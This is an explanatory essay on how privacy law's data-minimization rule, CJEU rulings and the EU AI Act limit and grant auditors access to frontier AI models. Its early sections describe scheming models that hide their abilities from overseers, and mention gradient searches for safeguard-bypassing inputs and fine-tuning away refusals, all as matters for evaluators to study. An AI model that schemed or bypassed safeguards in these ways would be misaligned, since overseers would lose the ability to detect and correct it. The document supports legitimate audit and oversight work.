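# Data minimization and the evidence needed to assess frontier AI risks

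## What a frontier AI audit is and what it asks to see

Data minimization is a rule in privacy law that the data companies and public authorities collect must be adequate, relevant and limited to what a stated purpose requires. A frontier AI audit is an outside examination of one of the most capable AI models, or of how its developer handles the model's risks. Auditors want to know whether a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and whether it acts in ways its developer did not intend. Much of the evidence on these questions is confidential, and some of it concerns people, including what users typed into a chatbot and personal details in the model's training text.

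Privacy law requires an authority to collect as little data as it can, but a safety audit may miss risks if the auditor cannot see enough evidence. It is unclear whether anyone can tell how much evidence an audit will need before it begins.

### Frontier models and their risks

Frontier AI models are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the word "frontier" to general-purpose models and systems that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. A model therefore stops being a frontier model once the best models are more than a year ahead of it, even if the model itself has not changed. Brundage and colleagues chose to define the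 class by capability rather than computing power or research spending because capability bears more directly on risk.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, distinguishes the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which is that network together with its user interface, data pipelines, safety filters and setting. One model can be part of many systems with different risks. Someone who tests a public chatbot is testing a system, and cannot always tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. Most of the debate about auditors' access concerns closed models, which outsiders can reach only through an interface the developer controls.

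A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could enable large-scale harm. Hurel and colleagues give as examples helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and automating cyberattacks. When assessing these capabilities, an auditor wants to know the most a model can do for a determined user, regardless of what it does for an ordinary one.

Misalignment concerns what a model tends to do. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it may deceive people, sabotage work or find ways to score well on a task without doing it. The most worrying form is scheming. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) describes a scheming AI as one that pursues unintended goals covertly and strategically, perhaps hiding its true abilities from the people meant to control it. Evaluators call tests for such tendencies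 propensity assessments, to distinguish them from capability tests. A single success proves that a model can do something, but a run of good behaviour is much weaker evidence that it lacks a harmful tendency, because the tendency may appear only in rare circumstances or when the model does not treat the situation as a test.

### What there is to examine in a model

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers, often many billions, that determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing an input. Unlike the weights, which stay the same between conversations, activations change with every word. Researchers study them for signs of what information the model represents about its situation.

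A gradient measures how sensitive one quantity is to changes in another. If L is a model's error on some task and w is one of its weights, the gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as w changes. Training uses gradients to decide which way to adjust each weight. An auditor can also use them to search efficiently for inputs that would bypass the model's safeguards.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. A standard formula turns these scores into token probabilities: the probability of token i, with score z_i, is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. Users normally see only the token the system picks. A model that was 99 per cent likely to begin with a refusal and one that was 55 per cent likely to do so can give users the same refusal, but an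 auditor who saw the probabilities could tell them apart.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes the model's weights. Developers use it, among other things, to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Auditors may want to use it to undo that training and find out what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. They may also ask for a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse.

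Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought can contain evidence of abilities or intentions that the final answer lacks. Hurel and colleagues list the raw chain of thought and a summary of it as separate items. An auditor who receives only the summary won't see any evidence it omits.

Safety classifiers are programs around a model that screen its inputs and outputs and block material that looks dangerous. Testing with the classifiers on shows how well the product resists misuse, while testing with them off shows what the model itself can do. OpenAI's account of incidents during outside cybersecurity tests describes an evaluation that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran with the cyber classifiers off to learn what the model itself could do. Evaluators call their access black-box, grey-box or white-box, depending on how far into the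 model they can reach.

### What makes an assessment an audit

In a frontier AI audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, independent outsiders rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They do both using deep, secure access to non-public information. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing something, whether or not the company has made a claim about it. A university group that tests a public chatbot is making an assessment, but it is not conducting an audit under this definition because it has no access to non-public information.

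Auditors need access to confidential material because they are an alternative to companies publishing everything for the world to judge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the usual reasons against full publication: some safety information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. In an audit, the auditor sees this material and the public gets the auditor's reasoned conclusions.

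The definition also covers the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor misjudges the risk despite correctly assessing the thing examined. A company may keep its best-known product under tight control while its staff use a less restricted model internally. Even an excellent public interface does little good if a thief can copy the weights from a poorly guarded server. They propose that auditors also examine other models, computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. This argument is awkward for data minimization because it gives an auditor a reason to widen almost any request.

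In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist, although a few recent reviews reached the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They compared existing practice with that of older industries. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks with a model and often had only days, while certification in aviation or nuclear power takes months. Most received only black-box access. They usually examined a model once, though developers kept changing their products afterwards. Milk, by contrast, is tested at the farm and again at the processing plant, and government regulators take random samples along the supply chain. Aviation regulators require companies to report incidents and treat safety as a property of the whole organization and its machinery, whereas AI evaluators concentrated on the model and seldom looked at the company's safety culture.

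Independence was weak as well. Developers took part voluntarily, under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and an evaluator who displeased a company could lose access to its next model. Financial auditors face a similar pressure, as the collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed, but mandatory audits, standard terms and public oversight offset some of it. Brundage and colleagues also see flaws in how other industries are overseen, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify itself. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so the paper also makes a case for their own profession, which is a reason for caution about how much auditing it recommends. Their description of the gaps is easier to check. Hurel and colleagues likewise found no agreed standard for how much access an evaluator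 should have, in a paper that had Google's support and drew on workshops that included AI companies.

### Who the auditors are

Broadly, an auditor is anyone outside the developer who examines a model or the developer's safety practices. Private evaluators work by agreement with the company. METR, a nonprofit, tests, among other things, how well models can carry out substantial tasks on their own. Apollo Research specializes in scheming, and Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. The company and the evaluator agree on what the evaluator may see, and the company can legally refuse a request.

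Outside assessors quickly gained closer access to AI companies in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four groups for a pilot inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms differ by group. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access" and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests.

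Four months is much longer than the few days that Brundage and colleagues complained of, but the company still decides the limits of access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and that safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of that. More than a hundred researchers, practitioners and heads of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter whose conditions include full editorial control for evaluators, no payment that depends on the findings, and openness about the access they received. That last condition lets readers of a clean report judge how much the evaluator could have found. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model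 safety’* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Government institutes are a second kind of auditor. The UK's AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, by Hurel and colleagues' count, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing agreements with developers. These institutes do not rely on the companies for income, but they need a company's consent for anything beyond public access.

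A regulator with legal powers can demand information and penalize a refusal. The European Commission has these powers over general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, and it may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. These experts may have the same skills as private evaluators, or even work for the same organizations, but they act with the Commission's authority and within its legal limits. A regulator doesn't have to negotiate for more information as a private evaluator does, but it must show that the law entitles it to what it requests. Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private bodies under public supervision, arguing that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology.

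### Four groups of information

An appendix to Brundage and colleagues' paper contains the most detailed list of what auditors might request, with dozens of items ranging from model weights to casual conversations with employees. For data minimization, these items fall into four groups.

Auditors first ask for access to the model, typically a helpful-only version, because they can learn little about what a model knows about a pathogen if it refuses to discuss it. Outside tests often covered only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally.

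Development information means facts about how a model was made and is used, such as its training data, source code, safeguards and internal tests. An auditor might ask for the prompts and full results of the company's cyberattack tests, then repeat a sample of the tests to check whether the company reported only favourable results.

Company records show how people made decisions. Auditors can use the log of a decision to release a model, for example, to check whether managers followed the company's published safety procedure. But in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says that auditors need access to people above all. He says an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. If he is right, auditors may gain little by demanding every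 document.

The remaining group is data about users or other people. An auditor could use a sample of real conversations to check whether the company's monitoring catches attempts at misuse, or whether a model that behaves well in tests behaves differently with the public. The people whose data the auditor requests have no part in the audit and probably do not know it is taking place.

The groups overlap somewhat. Training data is development information that can contain names and private details, and a decision log identifies the employees who took part. But the main legal obstacle differs from group to group. Weights and source code are chiefly trade secrets, information that is valuable to the company because it is secret, while user conversations are largely personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable living person. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy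 law restricts access to some datasets, trade-secret protection limits how widely companies can share others, and export controls may keep certain information from foreign nationals. The phrase "data minimization" is now also used outside privacy law. Hurel and colleagues list it as a security principle, alongside need-to-know and time-bound access, in a paper largely about preventing the theft of models and intellectual property.

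## What data minimization requires, and whose interests it protects

The most influential version of the rule is in Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. "Processing" covers nearly anything done with data, including collecting, reading, storing and sharing them. A developer that gives an auditor a file of conversations is therefore processing personal data, as is the auditor who opens the file, and both must follow the rule.

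### Purpose limitation and storage limitation

Whether a piece of data is necessary depends on what it is for, so minimization relies on another principle, called purpose limitation. An organization may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Ireland's Data Protection Commission adds in *Principles of Data Protection* that the organization should have determined its purposes by the time it collects the data. An auditor who wants to check whether a filter blocked requests for malware in March can justify asking for much less data than one whose stated purpose is "to assess safety", which could justify almost any request.

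Audits also tend to use data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax return wants help with the return, but an inspector may later use the conversation to test the company's monitoring. The GDPR permits a new purpose if the person consents, if the new purpose is compatible with the old one, or if a law provides for it as a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests. Article 5 treats scientific research and statistics as compatible purposes, subject to safeguards. That may help some private evaluators, but a review that a company commissions to keep a promise to a government may not count as research.

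Under storage limitation, another companion principle, an organization may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. The European Data Protection Board's *What are the basic processing principles under the GDPR* lists this among the basic rules for any organization. Auditors have a reason to resist it, since nobody can recheck a finding once the evidence is gone.

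Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, rather than the GDPR, binds the EU's own institutions, and its Article 4(1)(c) repeats the GDPR's minimization rule in the same words. The European Commission therefore follows the 2018 regulation when it examines a model, while a developer, a national regulator or a private evaluator in the EU follows the GDPR. The GDPR does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, so it may not apply if a government tests a model for intelligence purposes.

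### Enough data, and no more than needed

People usually cite data minimization as a reason to collect less data, but its requirement that data be "adequate" also sets a minimum, because collecting data that cannot serve their purpose intrudes on people without achieving that purpose.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a developer's employees used a helpful-only model for anything besides approved safety research. The company logs every session, with the employee's name and the full text. If one session in 1,000 was improper, a random sample of n sessions has about a 0.999ⁿ chance of containing no improper ones. By reading 200 sessions, the regulator would have only an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, it would have to read about 3,000. Reading only 200 would expose employees' work to a stranger without settling the regulator's question,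 even though the smaller sample looks more respectful of privacy.

The lower bound sets what data an organization needs if it processes data at all, but it does not entitle anyone to that data. The power to demand it has to come from elsewhere, such as a statute or a contract. If a company offers a private evaluator 200 sessions, the evaluator cannot use Article 5 to obtain 3,000. It can only decline to draw a conclusion, or say how weak the conclusion is.

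### Necessity, strict necessity and proportionality

Processing personal data is necessary only if the purpose could not be achieved with less intrusion. The Data Protection Commission qualifies this test by saying that an organization should process personal data only if it could not "reasonably" achieve the purpose otherwise. In the example of the log, the company might offer the regulator monthly totals of sessions for each team. The regulator could fairly refuse these, because they would show how much employees used the model but not what they used it for. The same log with codes in place of names would be enough. The regulator would need names only if it found a suspicious session and had to learn whose it was.

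Strict necessity applies the same test to every part of a request and leaves the requester less room for judgement. If the regulator wants a full year of the log mainly in case the earlier months turn out to be interesting, a court applying ordinary necessity might defer to that choice. Under strict necessity, the regulator would have to show why it could not answer its question with a shorter period, such as the eight weeks before the model's release.

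The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, applied the strict standard in a case about airline passengers' records. Its press release, *Tiesas spriedums lietā C-817/19* (2022), explains that the authorities' powers could extend only as far as strictly necessary. A country that faced no real and present or foreseeable terrorist threat could not require airlines to hand over the records for flights within the EU.

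Proportionality is a broader test that includes necessity. A measure must suit its aim, go no further than needed, and do no more harm than the aim justifies. Even if the regulator could answer its question only by reading every session with the names attached, doing so might still be disproportionate. Publishing a chart of how engineers spend their time would not justify that much exposure, but a well-founded suspicion that an employee was using the unrestricted model to research a pathogen might.

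A measure must be necessary to achieve its aim, however worthy that aim is. To make its roads safer, Latvia required its road safety authority to make drivers' penalty points available to the public. The CJEU ruled against the law because Latvia had not shown that public access was necessary for road safety, according to the press release *Απόφαση στην υπόθεση C-439/19 Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (2021).

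### The Latvian tax authority's request

In another Latvian case, C-175/20, the tax authority wanted data about many people because it did not yet know which of them to investigate. A company called SS runs a website where people advertise used cars. The authority could at first look up information about the cars and their sellers, but SS cut off its access, as Barbey recounts in *L'application du RGPD aux autorités fiscales* (2022).

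On 28 August 2018 the authority asked the company to restore its access and to supply, by 3 September, information about every advert placed in the "Passenger cars" section between 14 July and 31 August, according to the law firm Horten's *EU judgment Tax authorities must comply with GDPR in connection with controls*. *EU Tax Alert* (2022), from the law firm Loyens & Loeff, describes the request in more detail. The restored access was to cover the cars' chassis numbers and the sellers' telephone numbers. For each advert, the authority wanted the link, the text, and the make, model and price of the car, in a format that officials could filter. The request had no end date, and if the company could not restore access, it had to explain why and send the previous month's adverts by the third day of every month.

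Mikiver and Siitam point out in *Data-driven Public Administration and the GDPR* (2024) that the authority wanted to find out which advertisers might be breaking the law. It was not pursuing a particular offence. The company objected that the request was disproportionate and breached data minimization. The Latvian court hearing the dispute asked the CJEU how to apply the GDPR.

In *‘SS’ SIA v Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (2022), the CJEU held that a tax authority has to follow Article 5 like anyone else, unless a clear, precise and foreseeable law allows otherwise. The court neither approved the request nor struck it down. Wahl explains in *CJEU Rules on Scope of GDPR for Tax Authority Requests* (2022) that the authority could in principle demand such data if they were necessary for its specific purposes and the period of collection was no longer than strictly necessary.

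The law firm Eubelius explains in *Information requested by the tax authorities* (2022) that a tax authority requesting data must state its specific purposes, so that the company and the courts can check whether the transfer is lawful. The authority may not collect data generally and indiscriminately. It must also prove that it has limited both the amount of data and the period to what the purpose strictly requires.

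The CJEU left the Latvian court to apply these conditions. Under them, the less intrusive alternatives appear to be smaller versions of the same request, covering fewer adverts, fewer details about each one, or a shorter period. But Mikiver and Siitam note that, according to the ruling, collection without a time limit might be permissible.

Mikiver and Siitam regret that the CJEU did not settle how detailed the underlying law must be. A general power might be enough if the authority gives full reasons with each request. The ruling also covers only the request for data and leaves open what the authority may do with the data afterwards. Mikiver and Siitam argue that legislators should set detailed limits before officials screen large datasets for possible offenders, and that only important interests justify such screening. They contrast using aerial photographs to find fences too close to a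 neighbouring building, which is a matter of fire safety, with using them to find untidy lawns. By that standard, looking for signs that a model is helping people build weapons is a strong aim, but an auditor would still need a legal basis and would have to justify how much data it collects.

The ruling also has consequences for the company that receives a request. Eubelius warns that a company can be liable if it hands over personal data in response to an unlawful request. Mikiver and Siitam mention a Latvian internet provider that was fined 1.2 million euros in 2022 for passing customers' data to a debt collector. A developer that wants to cooperate with an auditor therefore has a legal reason to question a broad request, although a developer with something to hide could use the same reason as an excuse.

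### The Swedish staff register

In the Swedish case, C-268/21, the party that wanted the data already knew which document it needed. Norra Stockholm Bygg, a construction company known as Fastec, had built offices for a company called Per Nycander and sued it for the unpaid balance. Nycander replied that Fastec's staff had worked fewer hours than Fastec claimed. Swedish law requires building sites to keep an electronic register of everyone who works there, with their names, national identity numbers, and start and finish times, so that tax inspectors can detect undeclared work. Nycander asked the court to order production of the register for 1 August 2016 to 30 November 2017, in full or, failing that, without the identity numbers.

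Fastec objected that purpose limitation barred it from releasing the data for a billing dispute, because it had collected them for tax inspections. Two lower courts nevertheless ordered production of the full register. Under Swedish procedural law, judges weighed a document's value as evidence against the other side's interest in withholding it, and normally did not consider other people named in it.

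The CJEU held in *Norra Stockholm Bygg AB v Per Nycander AB* (2023) that courts deciding whether to order disclosure of a staff register must consider the interests of the workers listed in it. It described data minimization as an expression of the principle of proportionality, and weighed it against litigants' right to the evidence they need to prove their claims, which may include personal data about others. A judge must therefore ask whether the data are adequate and relevant, and whether less intrusive evidence would achieve the same objective.

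The CJEU gave testimony from selected witnesses as an example of less intrusive evidence. If using the register proved justified but only part of it was needed, the judge would have to consider further protections. One is pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes and keeps the key separate. The judge could also restrict public access to the case file, or forbid the parties from using the data for anything except the case.

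The witness example fits the mathematician Maurice Chiodo's view that auditors need people more than documents. An interview exposes far fewer people than a register covering sixteen months. But a builder's memory of his hours several years later is weaker evidence than a record of when he arrived and left. The CJEU asks whether less intrusive evidence would achieve the objective, so a judge need not accept a substitute that does not answer the main question.

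The CJEU also said that a judge may look at all the data to decide how much the other party should see. Minimization can therefore sometimes allow the person who judges necessity to see more of the evidence than the party who asked for it.

The case then returned to the Supreme Court of Sweden, which gave its final decision in December 2023 (*Case no. Ö 1750-20*). The justices gave heavy weight to Nycander's need for evidence. They thought the data was not very sensitive and that the dispute would hardly affect the workers. Fastec had asked for the register to be anonymized if it had to be disclosed, but the justices ordered that it be produced with the names included. They removed only the identity numbers, because Nycander had not explained in detail why it needed them as evidence. They did not discuss whether witnesses would have been enough.

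The case spent more than three years in the two highest courts, and data minimization removed one kind of information from the register. The outcome depended on the missing explanation, as it might in an audit. An auditor who can explain why each item is needed is in a much better position than one who requests a whole database because it may prove useful. Frontier auditors will often find it harder than Nycander did to give such explanations because, like the Latvian tax authority, they are looking for problems nobody has identified yet.

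### Privacy, secrecy and security

Both cases concerned information about people. Developers who object to an audit request may be protecting two other interests, their trade secrets and the security of their models, and the law treats these differently.

Privacy belongs to the people the data are about. The GDPR applies only to personal data, so it does not cover anonymous information, or a company's plans or inventions as such. Pseudonymized data generally remain personal data, because someone with the key can still link them to a person.

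A trade secret belongs to the company. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects it only if the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The directive leaves in place laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities. A regulator with the necessary legal powers can therefore demand a trade secret, but must normally keep it confidential. General principles of EU law also protect companies from disproportionate demands, as they do in competition investigations.

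Both developers and the public have an interest in security, which means preventing theft and misuse. If criminals steal a model's weights, the developer loses an expensive asset, and the criminals may use the model to attack other people. Even a company that favors openness may have good reason not to publish a method of bypassing its safeguards.

A measure that protects one interest may do nothing for another. Removing names from a document protects the employees in it but leaves the trade secrets exposed. A confidentiality agreement protects the company but does not make it lawful to collect users' conversations without need. Keeping the weights on the developer's own servers makes theft less likely and has little to do with anyone's privacy. The company can waive its own secrecy by agreeing to show an auditor its source code, but it cannot waive privacy on its users' behalf.

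Privacy law mainly governs two of the five items below, staff messages and user conversations. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message.

| Item | Is it personal data? | Is it a trade secret? | What could go wrong in a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Disputed, since models can memorize text about people | Usually, for a closed model | Anyone with a copy could run the model without the developer's safeguards |
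| Source code | Mostly not, apart from engineers' names in comments and change records | Usually | Rivals could copy training methods, and attackers could look for flaws |
| System prompt | Usually not, unless it includes details about a user | Possibly, until the company publishes it | Attackers could learn how to get around the instructions |
| Staff messages | Yes | Often in part | The messages might describe weaknesses the company has not fixed |
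| User conversations | Largely | Sometimes, including customers' own secrets | Strangers could read private matters, or copy a successful attempt at misuse |

The same information can also be personal data for one holder and not for another. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis, in *CJEU Reiterates Relative Nature of What Is ‘Personal Data’* (2023), discusses a case about vehicle identification numbers, the kind of chassis number that the Latvian authority wanted. Such a number identifies a car, and it becomes personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to the owner. Similarly, a code that identifies an employee in a software record could be personal data for the developer, who can look up the employee, but not for an outside auditor who may have no realistic means of doing so. User conversations are harder to anonymize, because someone who discusses their illness, employer and home town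 may be identifiable without a name.

Many of the items contain more than one kind of material. For example, an auditor who wants to know when a company changed a safety filter could receive the code's change history with the engineers' names removed. That would solve most of the privacy problem, leaving secrecy and security to be debated.

A developer that cites "data minimization" when refusing to release its weights is usually using a privacy-law term to defend its trade secrets or security. The refusal may still be right, but the developer needs to justify it on those grounds. Using the term this way also tends to leave out the GDPR's requirement that data be adequate for its purpose. The security principle of "need to know" restricts what an auditor may see, and Article 78(2) of the EU AI Act limits authorities to "strictly necessary" data of any kind, but neither includes that requirement.

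## How the EU AI Act limits and grants access to models

Article 78(2) of the EU AI Act allows authorities to request only "strictly necessary" data from AI companies. Articles 91 and 92 let the European Commission demand documents and evaluate models, and under a regulation the Commission adopted in July 2026, an evaluation may extend to the model's weights. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the Commission's powers under the Act among the broadest any government has claimed over frontier AI.

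Articles 91 and 92 concern general-purpose AI models, such as frontier language models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act has extra rules for models with "systemic risk". The legal definition, given in the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of *Article 92*, is a risk that arises from the most powerful capabilities of these models and could have a significant impact across the EU, for instance by harming public health or security on a large scale. The risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon would fit this definition.

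### Documents and evaluations

The Act calls a company that develops a model and puts it on the market a "provider". Under *Article 91* (on the European Commission's website), the Commission may require a provider to hand over the documentation the Act obliges it to keep, and any further information "necessary" to assess its compliance. The Commission may also request information for its scientific panel of independent experts if access is "necessary and proportionate" for the panel's tasks. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and the information required.

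*Article 92* lets the Commission's AI Office, or independent experts appointed by the Commission, evaluate a model. The Office may do this to check the provider's compliance, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel, and in this case the Act does not require it to request documents first. The Commission may request access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts to a model and receive its answers, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must state the purpose of the request and the reasons for it.

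The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Failing to provide required access can itself lead to a fine, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, but models that old are probably no longer at the frontier.

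According to the European Commission, the AI Office prefers to start with informal exchanges called "technical compliance dialogues". Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

### Does Article 78(2) cover general-purpose models?

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* reproduces the provision that limits these powers. Its first paragraph requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. Under the second paragraph, authorities may request only data that are "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk from "AI systems" and for exercising their powers. They must also have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data once they no longer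 need them for the original purpose.

Article 78(2) refers to "AI systems", but the Act has separate rules for systems, such as chatbots, and for the general-purpose models inside them. The article also refers to the EU's market surveillance regulation, a product safety law enforced mostly by national authorities. One could therefore argue that the strict limit applies to inspections of AI systems but not to the Commission's evaluations of models. Under that reading, the Commission would still have to act proportionately, but it would have more discretion.

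The wording as a whole favours the opposite reading. Article 78(2) applies to the authorities listed in the first paragraph, starting with the Commission, and covers the exercise of their powers under the Act, including those in Articles 91 and 92. Assessing the risk from AI systems and exercising a power make more sense as separate purposes than as cumulative conditions, which the word "and" could suggest. If they were cumulative, data would have to be strictly necessary for both, and the Commission could hardly ask to see the copyright policy that the Act requires providers to have, since that policy has little to do with the risks of any system.

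Other provisions support the same conclusion. A national authority investigating a high-risk system may obtain information about the underlying model through the AI Office. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75 AI Act*, the authority must keep that information confidential on the terms set by Article 78. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets detailed rules for evaluations, gives more direct support. Its Article 3(4) applies Article 78(2), with the necessary adjustments, to the independent experts the Commission appoints under Article 92. In that role, these experts evaluate only general-purpose models, so the Commission evidently believes that the strict limit can work for models.

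It would be odd if the limit bound an outside expert but not a Commission official running the same test. Article 78(2) binds "authorities", and a private expert isn't one. That is a simpler explanation for why the Commission had to extend it to experts than the one a sceptic might give, that it did not otherwise apply to model evaluations. The Commission's view does not bind the CJEU, but it would make it hard for the Commission to argue later that Article 78(2) has nothing to do with models.

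The question also matters less when the same company develops both the model and the product. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, a study of oversight bodies' access to information under the Act, explains that the AI Office then also has the powers of a market surveillance authority. If it used those powers to examine the company's chatbot, it would be assessing an AI system, and Article 78(2) would plainly apply.

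### Is access to a model "data"?

The first paragraph of Article 78 protects "information and data", as does Recital 167, the part of the Act's preamble that explains it. The second paragraph, which limits requests, mentions only "data", whereas Article 91 deals with "information" and Article 92 with "access". Lawyers for a provider or for the Commission could give great weight to these differences.

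There is a good reason to apply the strict necessity requirement to requests for access as well as requests for data. Model weights are data in any ordinary sense, and so are the answers an evaluator saves. But if an expert works on the provider's servers for a month, looks at the model's activations, and leaves with only a report, the Commission has requested access and arguably no data. If strict necessity applied only to requests for data, it would cover a request for ten pages of test results but not the month inside the provider's infrastructure, which is far more intrusive.

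Article 92(5) gives the broader reading modest textual support. It requires a provider that receives a request for access to "supply the information requested", which suggests that access is a way of supplying information. However, Article 91(5) contains nearly the same sentence, and the drafters may simply have copied it. Even on the narrow reading, whatever an evaluator records during the month would be data. Article 78(2) would then require the Commission to limit what it collected, but not how far into the model it looked.

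The duty to delete data is also less strict than it seems. The European Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. That period restarts when the Commission takes steps such as requesting access to a model, up to a maximum of ten years plus any time in court. The Commission may also reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly, and a provider facing a fine has a right to see the evidence. The Commission therefore has good reasons to keep transcripts of its tests for years, but it would have much less reason to keep a copy of the weights after the tests.

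### What the Commission can ask for under Article 2

The EU AI Act's implementing regulation on evaluations and proceedings entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). An implementing regulation fills in the details of a law and cannot override it. Article 2 of this regulation contains the rules on access.

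Paragraph 1 requires the Commission to specify in its decision the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including the time limit. It may also set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model must respond and how many requests it must handle. These details can determine whether a test works. An evaluator who needs 100,000 answers but may send only 50 prompts an hour would wait more than eleven weeks. The preamble gives proportionality as one reason for requiring the Commission to specify these details. A precise decision lets a provider see what the Commission wants and object to a particular item.

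Paragraph 2 requires the access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It may include:

- access through an API, or the provider's internal access
- source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- inspecting and modifying the system state during interaction with the model
- all levels of access that the provider gives its employees

The regulation does not define "system state", but the term plausibly covers a model's activations. An evaluator could then pause the model partway through an answer, change some of the activations and see how the answer changes. Employee-level access is not an upper limit, because the access "may include but is not limited to" it. But the article concerns access to the model, so it does not entitle the Commission to read staff messages or attend meetings just because employees can. To get internal records, the Commission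 would have to make a request under Article 91 and show that the records were necessary.

"Appropriate" is a weaker standard than "necessary". If the Commission wanted to know what a model can do in a cyberattack when it does not refuse, holding the weights would be appropriate, because its experts could fine-tune the refusals away. It would not be necessary if the provider could offer a helpful-only version through an API and the Commission could check that it was the right model. An implementing regulation ranks below the Act, so its use of "appropriate" cannot override the requirement of strict necessity where Article 78(2) applies.

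The same paragraph requires providers to ensure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". This partly serves the same purpose as the GDPR's adequacy requirement, but the duty falls on the provider. A provider that opened an API but cut off the Commission's tests after a few prompts would not comply.

Paragraph 3 lets the Commission require the provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

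Paragraph 4 requires the provider to give the Commission access, without undue delay and within the time limit, to all the elements of the model that are "necessary" to achieve the objectives in Article 92(1). Those objectives are assessing compliance or investigating systemic risk in general, whereas paragraph 2 refers to the objectives of the particular evaluation. Almost any part of a model could be necessary for investigating systemic risk in general. A provider could argue that it need not give access to any other elements, and this argument is stronger if the Commission has stated a narrow purpose, such as testing whether the model can find flaws in industrial control software.

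### From the March draft to the July text

The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, quoted much of the draft, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* summarized it. The final text kept all the types of access that industry groups had criticized and added more conditions on how the Commission uses them.

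| Subject | March draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Link between access and purpose | No necessity test, according to the software association BSA | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | On the list | On the list |
| System state | "inspect and modify system state interaction with the model" | Inspect and modify the state "during interaction with the model" |
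| Employee-level access | All levels that employees have | All levels that employees have, expressly without making this the limit |
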